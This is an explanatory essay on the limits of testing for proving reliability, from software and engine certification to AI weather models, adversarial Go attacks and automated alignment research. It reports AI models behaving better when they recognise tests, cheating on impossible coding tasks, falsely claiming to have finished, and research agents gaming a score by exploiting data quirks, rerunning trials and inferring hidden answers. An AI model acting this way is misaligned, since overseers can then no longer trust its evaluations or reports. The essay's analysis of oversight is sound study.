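The figure of one failure per billion hours comes from real requirements. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini recall that requirements of this kind for some safety-critical systems prompted their original paper, written 20 years earlier.

In that paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a long clean run tells someone who starts with no opinion about a program. If every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, then after T hours without a failure

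P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

Setting t equal to T gives one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year without failing. For the chance of failure in the next hour to drop to one in a billion, T has to be about a billion hours. Someone could justify more confidence with less testing only by starting with very strong beliefs about the program. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible grounds for such beliefs, including a careful development process and experience with similar products, and concluded that none of this evidence could make up for so large a shortfall in testing.

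Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to record how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix faults, and to extrapolate. They showed that this still takes far too much testing when the target is so demanding. The last remaining faults are the rarest, and the tester can learn little about them from earlier failures.

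Another way is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the answer that most versions give. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

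If just 1% of each version's failures also affect the other, the pair fails once in 10 million hours instead of the calculated once in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments cannot establish independence at the level required, because measuring such rare joint failures takes as long as testing the whole system directly. An overseer who trusts an answer because two AI models agree on it faces the same problem.

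People nevertheless fly in aircraft that depend on software. Regulators approve this software largely because of how engineers developed it, with documented requirements, reviews and tests of each part. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an aviation standard that does not recommend methods for predicting reliability, because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Evidence from use accumulates later. If 10,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 30 million hours a year and would need a century to reach 3 billion.

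An overseer of AI cannot easily borrow this solution, because nobody wrote a neural network's settings line by line to meet a requirement, and so there is no comparable trail of decisions to review. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Modest claims are enough for much AI work. A translator that makes a serious mistake in one document in 2,000 may be good enough for a shop's catalogue, and a few thousand tests could establish that rate.

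### A test has to resemble use

The 3/n bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system handles ordinary cases perfectly but always fails on an odd kind that makes up one case in 10,000. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen cases has a 74% chance of containing none of the odd ones. If it contains none, the tester correctly reports that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A customer then uses the same system where one case in 20 is odd, and it fails 5% of the time.

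Software may also show new errors when its operating conditions change only slightly, according to FAS's essay on missile defence, *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*. It is hard to know which changes matter, and people had to decide this in two fields where they could hardly test the real thing.

Donald MacKenzie, one of the sociologists who interviewed the weapons designers, had earlier written *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. It describes how the US Air Force tested the accuracy of its long-range missiles by moving some from their silos to California and firing them across the Pacific at a lagoon in the Marshall Islands. In a war, the missiles would have flown north towards the Soviet Union, from silos where they had stood ready for years.

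Critics argued that the Earth's gravity varies along the northern route in ways that might push every missile off target in the same direction. Firing more missiles across the Pacific could not reveal such an error. The missiles' defenders replied that satellites had mapped the gravity field well enough to correct for these variations, and that guidance instruments work the same way in any direction. In 1974 James Schlesinger, then secretary of defence, told senators that the Pacific flights were not very helpful for judging accuracy against Soviet targets.

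MacKenzie observed that people's positions often followed their interests. Some critics preferred bombers, and many defenders built or commanded missiles. This led him to ask whether there is "a solid foundation of technical fact" beneath such disputes (quoted in Loukissas 2006, *Reading Response*). He doubted it, because a determined critic can always find another difference between a test and a war. He also found that the people who built the guidance systems doubted them more than the people who relied on them, because the builders had seen the weaknesses.

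But the two sides' arguments may not have been equally good. Scientists had measured the gravity field with satellites, so the defenders had evidence independent of the missile flights that this difference was small. The flights alone could not have shown that. People who test an AI rarely have such independent evidence.

Jet engine tests show how even careful people can choose the wrong conditions. In LSE's *Epistemological Chicken*, the sociologist John Downer describes how engineers fire dead birds into a running engine. The engine has to withstand a single four-pound bird, or an eight-pound bird if the engine is very large, and then two volleys of smaller birds. It fails if, after the large bird, it catches fire, bursts through its casing or cannot be shut down.

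The US aviation regulator sets these conditions, with advice from engine makers. The conditions are based on records of past bird strikes and on engineers' judgement about which impacts do the most harm. Eschenfelder (2000), in *Jet Engine Certification Standards*, complained on behalf of American airline pilots that no engine in the world was certified to keep running after swallowing one goose, since to pass, an engine only had to fail safely.

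In January 2009, geese weighing about eight pounds each disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York. The pilots landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. The accident investigators noticed a gap in the engine tests that used smaller birds. Engineers ran the fan at full speed, which is hardest on the blades, but at the lower fan speed used in a climb, more of the bird gets past the fan into the core, where the fuel burns. The test that looked harshest therefore didn't cover this risk to the core. An industry working group, whose report is listed in AIA (2025), considered the investigators' recommendations and data on bird strikes, and in 2023 the regulator added a test at the fan speed used in a climb.

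Engineers worked out which test was missing because they understood how air and debris move through an engine. If an AI had designed the engine on principles no engineer understood, the engineers could still have recorded the accident, but they might not have known which test to add.

### Hurricanes

Weather forecasting is one of the best fields for judging an AI by its results. Agencies traditionally forecast by simulating the physics of the atmosphere, whereas AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. Forecasters do not need to understand these patterns to check the forecasts, because within days they can compare each forecast with the actual weather.

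In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested several AI models on tropical cyclones, such as hurricanes and typhoons. For each storm, every model produced an ensemble of about 50 slightly different forecasts to represent the range of paths the storm might take. The researchers turned the predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position.

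Google DeepMind's model FGN did better than the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could score. The average difference in scores means that FGN typically gave the storm's true position about two and a half times as much probability density as the ensemble did. The comparison counted only forecasts in which a tracking program could find the storm, but the program also found it more often in FGN's forecasts.

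The results from the 2026 season are also good. Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that up to early September, DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its advantage reached 30% for forecasts five days ahead. It predicted the storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

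Good average scores can hide a weakness. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the map in global climate simulations, so a model could forecast them badly without much effect on its worldwide score. When Chalumeau and colleagues looked at the storms separately, they found that the AI models beat the physics-based ensemble by more there than elsewhere but underestimated the strongest winds. One likely reason is that the models learned mainly from a reconstruction of past weather that makes cyclones too weak. Further training on better data did not remove the bias. Checking the forecasts only against that reconstruction would have made the models look better than they were.

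It is harder to find out how a model will handle a storm stronger than any it was trained on. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this without waiting for such a storm. They trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any cyclones of Category 3 or above. They then tested both versions on real storms of Category 5, the highest category.

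Two versions of a weather model, one trained with strong cyclones and one without, were about equally good at forecasting the world's weather in general, so ordinary test scores would not have told them apart. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not extrapolate from weaker ones to forecast Category 5 storms accurately. Other versions were trained without the strong cyclones of just one ocean region. These had some success with Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere.

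FourCastNet is older than the models that did well in 2025 and 2026, and it produced a single forecast instead of an ensemble. Other research points to similar trouble with rare events. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, also an older AI model, predicted typhoons' paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse when a typhoon turned suddenly. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a more recent comparison in which physics-based models beat AI at forecasting record-breaking extremes.

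The AI now has a strong record on the paths of ordinary hurricanes, and none of this is a reason to prefer the old forecasts for those. But the physics-based models are worth keeping in use, since they may do better on a storm with no precedent. Overseers in other fields could also copy the design of the 2025 experiment by training a version of their AI without the hardest known cases and then testing it on them. This requires an extra training run, and the result applies strictly to that version, but it gives some idea of how the AI would perform on cases outside the range of its training data.

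### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's by surrounding them. Computer programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. One strong program, KataGo, learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves, then searches through the positions that might follow.

In 2022 a group of researchers trained another program solely to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the strategy it found. The program lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around some of the program's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, on the researchers' website, the program won 97.3% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move,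 which is enough for superhuman play.

The attacking program was otherwise a poor player. *Human games*, another page of the site, records that one of the researchers, a novice, beat it in both of their games. KataGo beats the best humans, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker, so a single rating of strength cannot describe all three results.

People could also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts his level at about sixth dan, roughly equivalent to an international master at chess. The same article reports that KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until a move or two before it lost its stones, so the estimate gave no warning.

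KataGo's creator, David Wu, explained the weakness in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare when the program plays itself, so it gets too little practice with them. Rings also come in a vast number of variations, depending on their size, the space inside them and the state of the groups around them, and what the program learns about one variation does not carry over well to the rest.

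Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. Wu had already added examples of rings to KataGo's training. The researchers also put a version of the program through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to resist. Finally, they built a program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the design of the old one was to blame. Wu's version no longer lost to the original attack, and the version that went through nine rounds rarely lost to attacks it had trained against. But the researchers then trained new attackers, and these beat all three:

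| Repaired program | Positions searched per move | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on more rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table used some kind of ring. Another attack exploited a rule against repeating a position. The rule hardly ever affects the best move, but the attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when that version searched 512 positions. The repairs made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won just 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program.

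In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a neural network handle such positions reliably. People, by contrast, usually understand the idea after a few examples.

In ordinary play, the programs are still stronger than humans. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one (Kang 2026, in Korea's *Electronic Times*). But he had a head start of two stones, because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

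KataGo had played an enormous number of games before anyone found the ring attack. Its record was good evidence of how it would fare against people trying to play well, but not against an opponent looking for its blind spots. A long clean record is therefore much weaker evidence in banking or computer security, where fraudsters and hackers look for weaknesses, than in weather forecasting, where the weather does not respond to the forecaster's mistakes.

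The result is also somewhat encouraging for people who oversee AI, because the attacking program found a serious flaw in a far better player without being good at Go itself. It needed only many attempts and a clear sign of who had won. Overseers who lack a skill can therefore run the same kind of search, if they can recognise a failure.

### Systems that recognise a test

A Go program plays the same way whether or not a game is a test, but a language model processes the whole situation and may detect signs that it is being tested. A company might look invented, for example, or a temptation might seem too convenient. If the model behaves better whenever it detects such signs, more tests of the same sort won't reveal how it behaves in use. Similarly, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them.

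Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed some of the internal signals linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules in 13% of tests before special training and 0.4% afterwards. But the model also mentioned being tested more often after the training, and such mentions made it less likely to break the rules, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. These models date from 2025, and more capable models are probably better at recognising tests.

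A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests count as evidence, so the bound becomes

p < 3 / ((1 − r) × n)

If a model passes all 3,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests (r = 0.9), only the other 300 count, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If it recognises every test, the formula gives no limit. The tester also does not know r. The share of tests in which the model mentions its suspicion is only a lower estimate of r, because the model may recognise a test without saying so.

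The most promising remedy is for an overseer to let the model do ordinary work, then choose some of it at random and examine it closely. Because the work is chosen afterwards, the model has no test to detect in advance, and the sample reflects real use. But this only works for failures that people can recognise in the finished work and that do limited harm before anyone looks.

### Where tests are enough

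How many clean trials an overseer needs depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose each use of a system brings a benefit B and each failure causes a loss C. After n clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so the expected loss per use could be as high as 3C/n. For the benefit to exceed even that loss, the overseer needs

n > 3C/B

A system that plans delivery routes might save $5 a trip but waste $500 when it goes badly wrong. About 300 clean trials would be enough. An AI that runs a regional power grid in a new way might save $10,000 a day but risk a blackout costing $10 billion. By the same rule, it would need 3 million clean days, or more than 8,000 years. If the possible loss has no limit, no number of trials is enough.

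Overseers can often reduce C instead of increasing n. The grid's operators could try the method in one small town, with the old control system ready to take over within seconds. A failure might then cost $100,000, and 30 clean days would meet the rule. But those days would be evidence only about one small town in one season. A heatwave or a larger network could bring conditions the trial didn't include, so the operators would have to expand in steps and keep the old system ready at each step.

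Quick feedback makes it possible to rely on test results. Hurricane forecasters learn within a week whether a forecast was right, so they can stop relying on a model that has begun to do badly. If an AI's method were tried in one town and the results took ten years to arrive, the operators would have expanded it to the whole region long before they knew how the town had fared. They would also have replaced the AI several times, so the results would describe a system that no longer existed.

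Test results are enough when failures show up quickly, the overseer can run many trials, the worst possible loss is bounded, and the work to come resembles the work already tested. Resemblance is the hardest condition to establish without know-how, because somebody has to judge which differences matter. Overseers can make that judgement easier by limiting what they use the system for, paying people to look for cases where it fails, and watching for signs that its work has changed. Forecasting an ordinary hurricane's path meets all four conditions, while setting a national economic policy meets hardly any, partly because the government can try it only once.

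## What if the work can be neither proved nor tested?

Safety research includes important work that people can neither prove correct nor fully test. A government that follows an AI's economic advice can later check whether prices and wages moved as the AI predicted, but a company that releases a dangerous AI model may find out only through the disaster it hoped to avoid. AI companies have begun to hand some of this research to AI systems.

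Much of the work that can be neither proved nor tested concerns alignment, which means getting an AI to do what its developers intend. Nobody can at present prove that a large model is aligned. A proof would need a formal statement of good behaviour in every situation, and nobody has one. The decisive test would be to give the model a real opportunity to cause serious harm, which is too dangerous. Researchers instead stage temptations, study weaker models and look for warning signs inside the network. If one of these substitutes reveals no problem, either the model is safe or the test is poor. Researchers can't tell which without already knowing whether the model is safe, which is a version of the experimenter's regress.

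In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to do this work faster. According to AXRP's podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

### How convincing research could mislead

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a plan could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. The paper considers a series of models, each of which helps people study its successor. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the successor is to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the successor, which then helps to assess the next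 model. A mistake about one model can therefore affect the assessments of all the later ones.

Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has a clear standard of success, such as whether a proof is valid. A fuzzy task has no such standard, though people can still judge some easily. For example, they reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define exactly what one looks like. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one. If people approve wrong answers to such questions, training on their approval teaches an AI to give those answers. The same people will probably miss the errors when they review its work.

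Even a task that looks well defined requires many small judgements. An AI that writes a test for scheming has to choose the situation, the wording and how to interpret the results. It might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

Human scientists also make bad judgements, but later work often corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research cannot count on this, because a scheming model may do irreversible harm before anyone corrects the assessment. Their argument applies only to the worst failures. They accept that people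 can often catch misbehaviour in current models and that developers can learn from it.

AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones for several reasons. Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, produce more research than people can read carefully, and may come to rely on arguments that nobody can follow. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Newer models have replaced both. The testers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but reviewers of real research seldom know whether a task can be done.

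Reviewers who expect hidden errors may trust all AI research less. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. But discounting each paper a little does not help much if many papers share the same error, because enough of them together will still look conclusive.

### Five studies with one flaw

Research can mislead people even when every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, so if the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails.

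A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose people start out thinking that a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Five studies test it in different ways. A safe model passes every test, while a dangerous model has a one-in-three chance of passing each. The model passes all five. If the studies are independent, a dangerous model would do this with probability

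(1/3)⁵ = 1/243 ≈ 0.004

and the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to about 0.4%.

Now suppose that all five studies assume the model cannot tell a test from ordinary use, and that there is a 10% chance that it can. A dangerous model that can tell will behave well and pass everything. The probability that a dangerous model passes all five becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.104

and the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.104/1.104, or about 9.4%. That is more than 20 times the first estimate.

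Each study could correctly report a 10% chance that the assumption they share is false. The mistake comes from multiplying the results as if the assumption could fail in one study and hold in the others. A hundred more studies of the same kind could not bring the risk below about 9.1%. One more study that did not need the assumption, and was otherwise no better than the rest, would bring it down to 3.3%. An overseer who receives many reassuring studies should therefore ask which single assumption most of them depend on, and how likely it is to be false.

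Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They used data from years when house prices kept rising to estimate how often mortgages would default together, so securities that combined thousands of mortgages looked much safer than they were.

The example is easier than real research because everyone in it knows the shared assumption and its probability. In practice, an assumption may be so familiar that nobody writes it down. The connections between papers can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that ruled this out becomes unreliable at once. An AI could pick a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice.

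### How alike are AI systems' mistakes?

Human researchers share assumptions too, so the question is how much worse the problem is with AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in forecasting crowds. If k forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation r, their average forecast is about as good as that of

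k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. Three models with r = 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with r = 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong, but that is true of people as well.

Taking a majority vote among models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

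More capable models also make more similar mistakes, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes were also more similar among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Choosing checkers from different companies may not solve the problem, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Variety probably still helps, because mixed panels corrected more of their mistakes than panels of copies of one model in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues.

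Researchers measured these shared errors by comparing the models' answers with known outcomes, legal answers or human preferences. Nobody can yet check answers in this way about whether a future model is safe.

### Judging by experiment and judging by thought

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful, because he thinks people can judge much of this research well. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only need to check whether a number, such as a model's error rate, has improved. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, they interpret experiments and check calculations. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, they can only think and argue about the work.

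This division is about how people check the work, not how much thought it takes. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test it. People have a good record of judging experimental science and a much weaker one in philosophy, where disagreements persist. Carlsmith counts much alignment research as experimental. This research has an advantage over biology, since researchers can run experiments on a model at the speed of a computer.

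He proposes automating the experimental research first, then using it to find better ways of judging the rest. AI researchers could run large numbers of experiments on debate and other methods of oversight. Overseers could also examine the process that produced a piece of work. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still find out who wrote and reviewed it. Overseers of an AI could study how it behaves on many other tasks and look for signs of deception in its internal workings.

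This seems a sensible order of work, but experiments do not remove the need for judgement. Researchers can run an experiment correctly and still measure something other than what they think. Even if an AI reports every flaw it finds in a study, people can check each one but cannot easily check whether it missed any. Carlsmith accepts that somebody has to combine the results into a risk assessment, and that this step is partly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues expect overconfidence at this same step.

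### Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable". In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike recalls that several models cheated on tests or lied in early 2025, and recalls writing a worried memo to colleagues. Over the following months, scores improved greatly on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into bad behaviour and a third judges the result. Simple remedies worked well. After Anthropic added training data aimed at reducing harmful behaviour by AI agents, such behaviour fell to almost zero in its audits and stayed there.

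Other people became more hopeful too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models are also better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, describes most current models as pretty well aligned. The disagreement is mainly about models that people will no longer understand.

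Leike thinks people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take on the work of aligning a superintelligence. People should be able to judge such an AI because the work is in their own field. But Leike says alignment work is now on "easy mode", since people can still read and understand what models produce. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Leike hopes that AIs doing research can make up for poor taste in choosing projects by trying many things, then repeating the most interesting results.

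In the discussion that followed, Jacob Pfau, who later wrote the paper with Bowkis, replied that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field run by a few closely related models would lose that protection. Pfau also argued that fuzzy judgements run through all research, so nobody can separate them out and check them. Leike answered that people would still review the important results and could instruct the models to avoid shared errors. Leike thought most of the small judgements do not matter much, but agreed that poor performance on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weaknesses.

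Pfau then described something much like tacit knowledge. Experienced scientists develop a feel for which projects will be productive but find it hard to explain. An AI that does many papers' worth of research in a week would develop such a feel from far more experience than any person has. Its developers could let it steer the research even when they do not understand its reasons, or they could insist on reasons they can follow and accept slower progress.

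Leike's argument is strongest for the period when AI researchers are about as good as human ones, because human reviewers still have the know-how to judge their work. How much it helps depends on how long that period lasts and how much the AI researchers can settle before it ends.

### Relying on skills to carry over

If people cannot judge a fuzzy task, they can train an AI on a related task that they can judge and rely on the skill carrying over. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, developers want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can score. An AI that predicts them well may have learned what makes models lie, or only the quirks of those tests. If the tests do not measure honesty, the training will not teach the AI to measure it either.

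Carlsmith suggests gathering evidence from easier problems that people can check. Suppose people can mark physics problems of difficulty one and two, but not three. They train an AI on difficulty one and test it on difficulty two. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it at difficulty three. But skills do not always carry over where people expect. For example, Go programs trained on some rings of stones still misjudged others. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to judge the hard task itself.

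Methods such as debate break a hard task into pieces that are meant to be easier to judge. Some pieces will still be matters of judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another model. Existing methods also have no good way to combine judgements about the pieces when each is uncertain and several depend on the same assumption.

### Sandwiching and weak-to-strong training

Researchers have tried to imitate the problem with tasks whose answers they know. In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, they choose a task at which an AI is more capable than non-experts but less so than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and experts mark the result only at the end. The non-experts stand in for people overseeing a superhuman system.

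The 2022 experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* was a simplified version. People answered specialist exam questions and questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes they had. They could consult a chatbot that often made mistakes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
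| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but they were sometimes confidently wrong. When their combined vote on an exam question had the highest possible confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. The experiment was also easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked.

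Weak-to-strong training replaces the human overseer with a weaker AI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, some of them wrongly, and the researchers trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the correct answers. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

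PGR = (trained − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's score, "trained" is the large model's score after learning from the small one, and "ceiling" is its score after learning from the correct answers. If the three scores are 60%, 75% and 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means the small model's mistakes didn't lower the large model's score. Later research, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same measure.

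The large model nearly always did better than its supervisor, although it could have copied all of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues think it already had most of the skill and learned from the labels which skill to use. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to RLHF, large models usually recovered only about 10%.

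When the gap between the two models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with a mathematical analysis, which finds that the student needs a good supervisor and should not fit the supervisor's labels too closely.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder than the experiment. Large models have been trained on a great deal of human writing, so a human overseer's mistakes may be easier for them to imitate than a small model's. That writing also contains many examples of the skills in the experiment but none of a skill that no person has, so it may be harder to get a model to use such a skill.

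### Nine agents and a score

In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents research weak-to-strong training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent proposed methods, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The main task was again to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, with two small open models as supervisor and student.

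Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.23). The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour. The comparison favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the people tuned known ones, but the agents still closed almost the whole gap.

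The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different direction to explore. Without assigned directions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas, as one might expect of copies of the same model.

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging mathematics and computer code. The best one worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also adapted one of the top methods to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not found a good way to get preferences from the larger model, but it remains uncertain whether the method helps at that scale.

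The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, repeated training runs until chance produced a good one, and used the scoring system to work out some of the hidden answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Because the agents could check their score as often as they liked, the 0.97 figure may be somewhat too high. The trials on new tasks are better evidence that the methods work.

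Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. Some were strange, though, such as one that kept only the training examples whose labels fitted the way the large model already grouped similar texts. Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward only results, AI systems will eventually produce "alien science", ideas that people find hard to verify. They suggest training the agents to make their work legible. This could help, but it would also reward explanations that only seem clear, much as RLHF can reward answers that only seem right.

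### Ten known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents repair actual faults in models. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery and invented facts, and measured each with several tests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to two days looking for ways to train it out of a small open model. The best method for each fault also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked to raise the score on only one test, the improvements did not carry over to other tests.

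The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

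Chen and colleagues' experiment had more careful safeguards against cheating than the earlier one. Each agent described its method before seeing any results, and another AI compared the description with the code. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly repeated runs in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 was chosen as a final result. But the AI that confirmed the cases was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

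In the same study, small pieces of evidence also added up to a warning. To avoid other damage from the repairs, the researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities. On a test of following instructions, all ten repaired models did worse than before, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to be chance, so every model passed. But if the repairs had no effect, ten drops out of ten would be about as likely as ten heads in a row, roughly one in 1,000. The true figure is somewhat higher because some of the ten started from the same model. Even so, the repairs probably made the models worse at following instructions.

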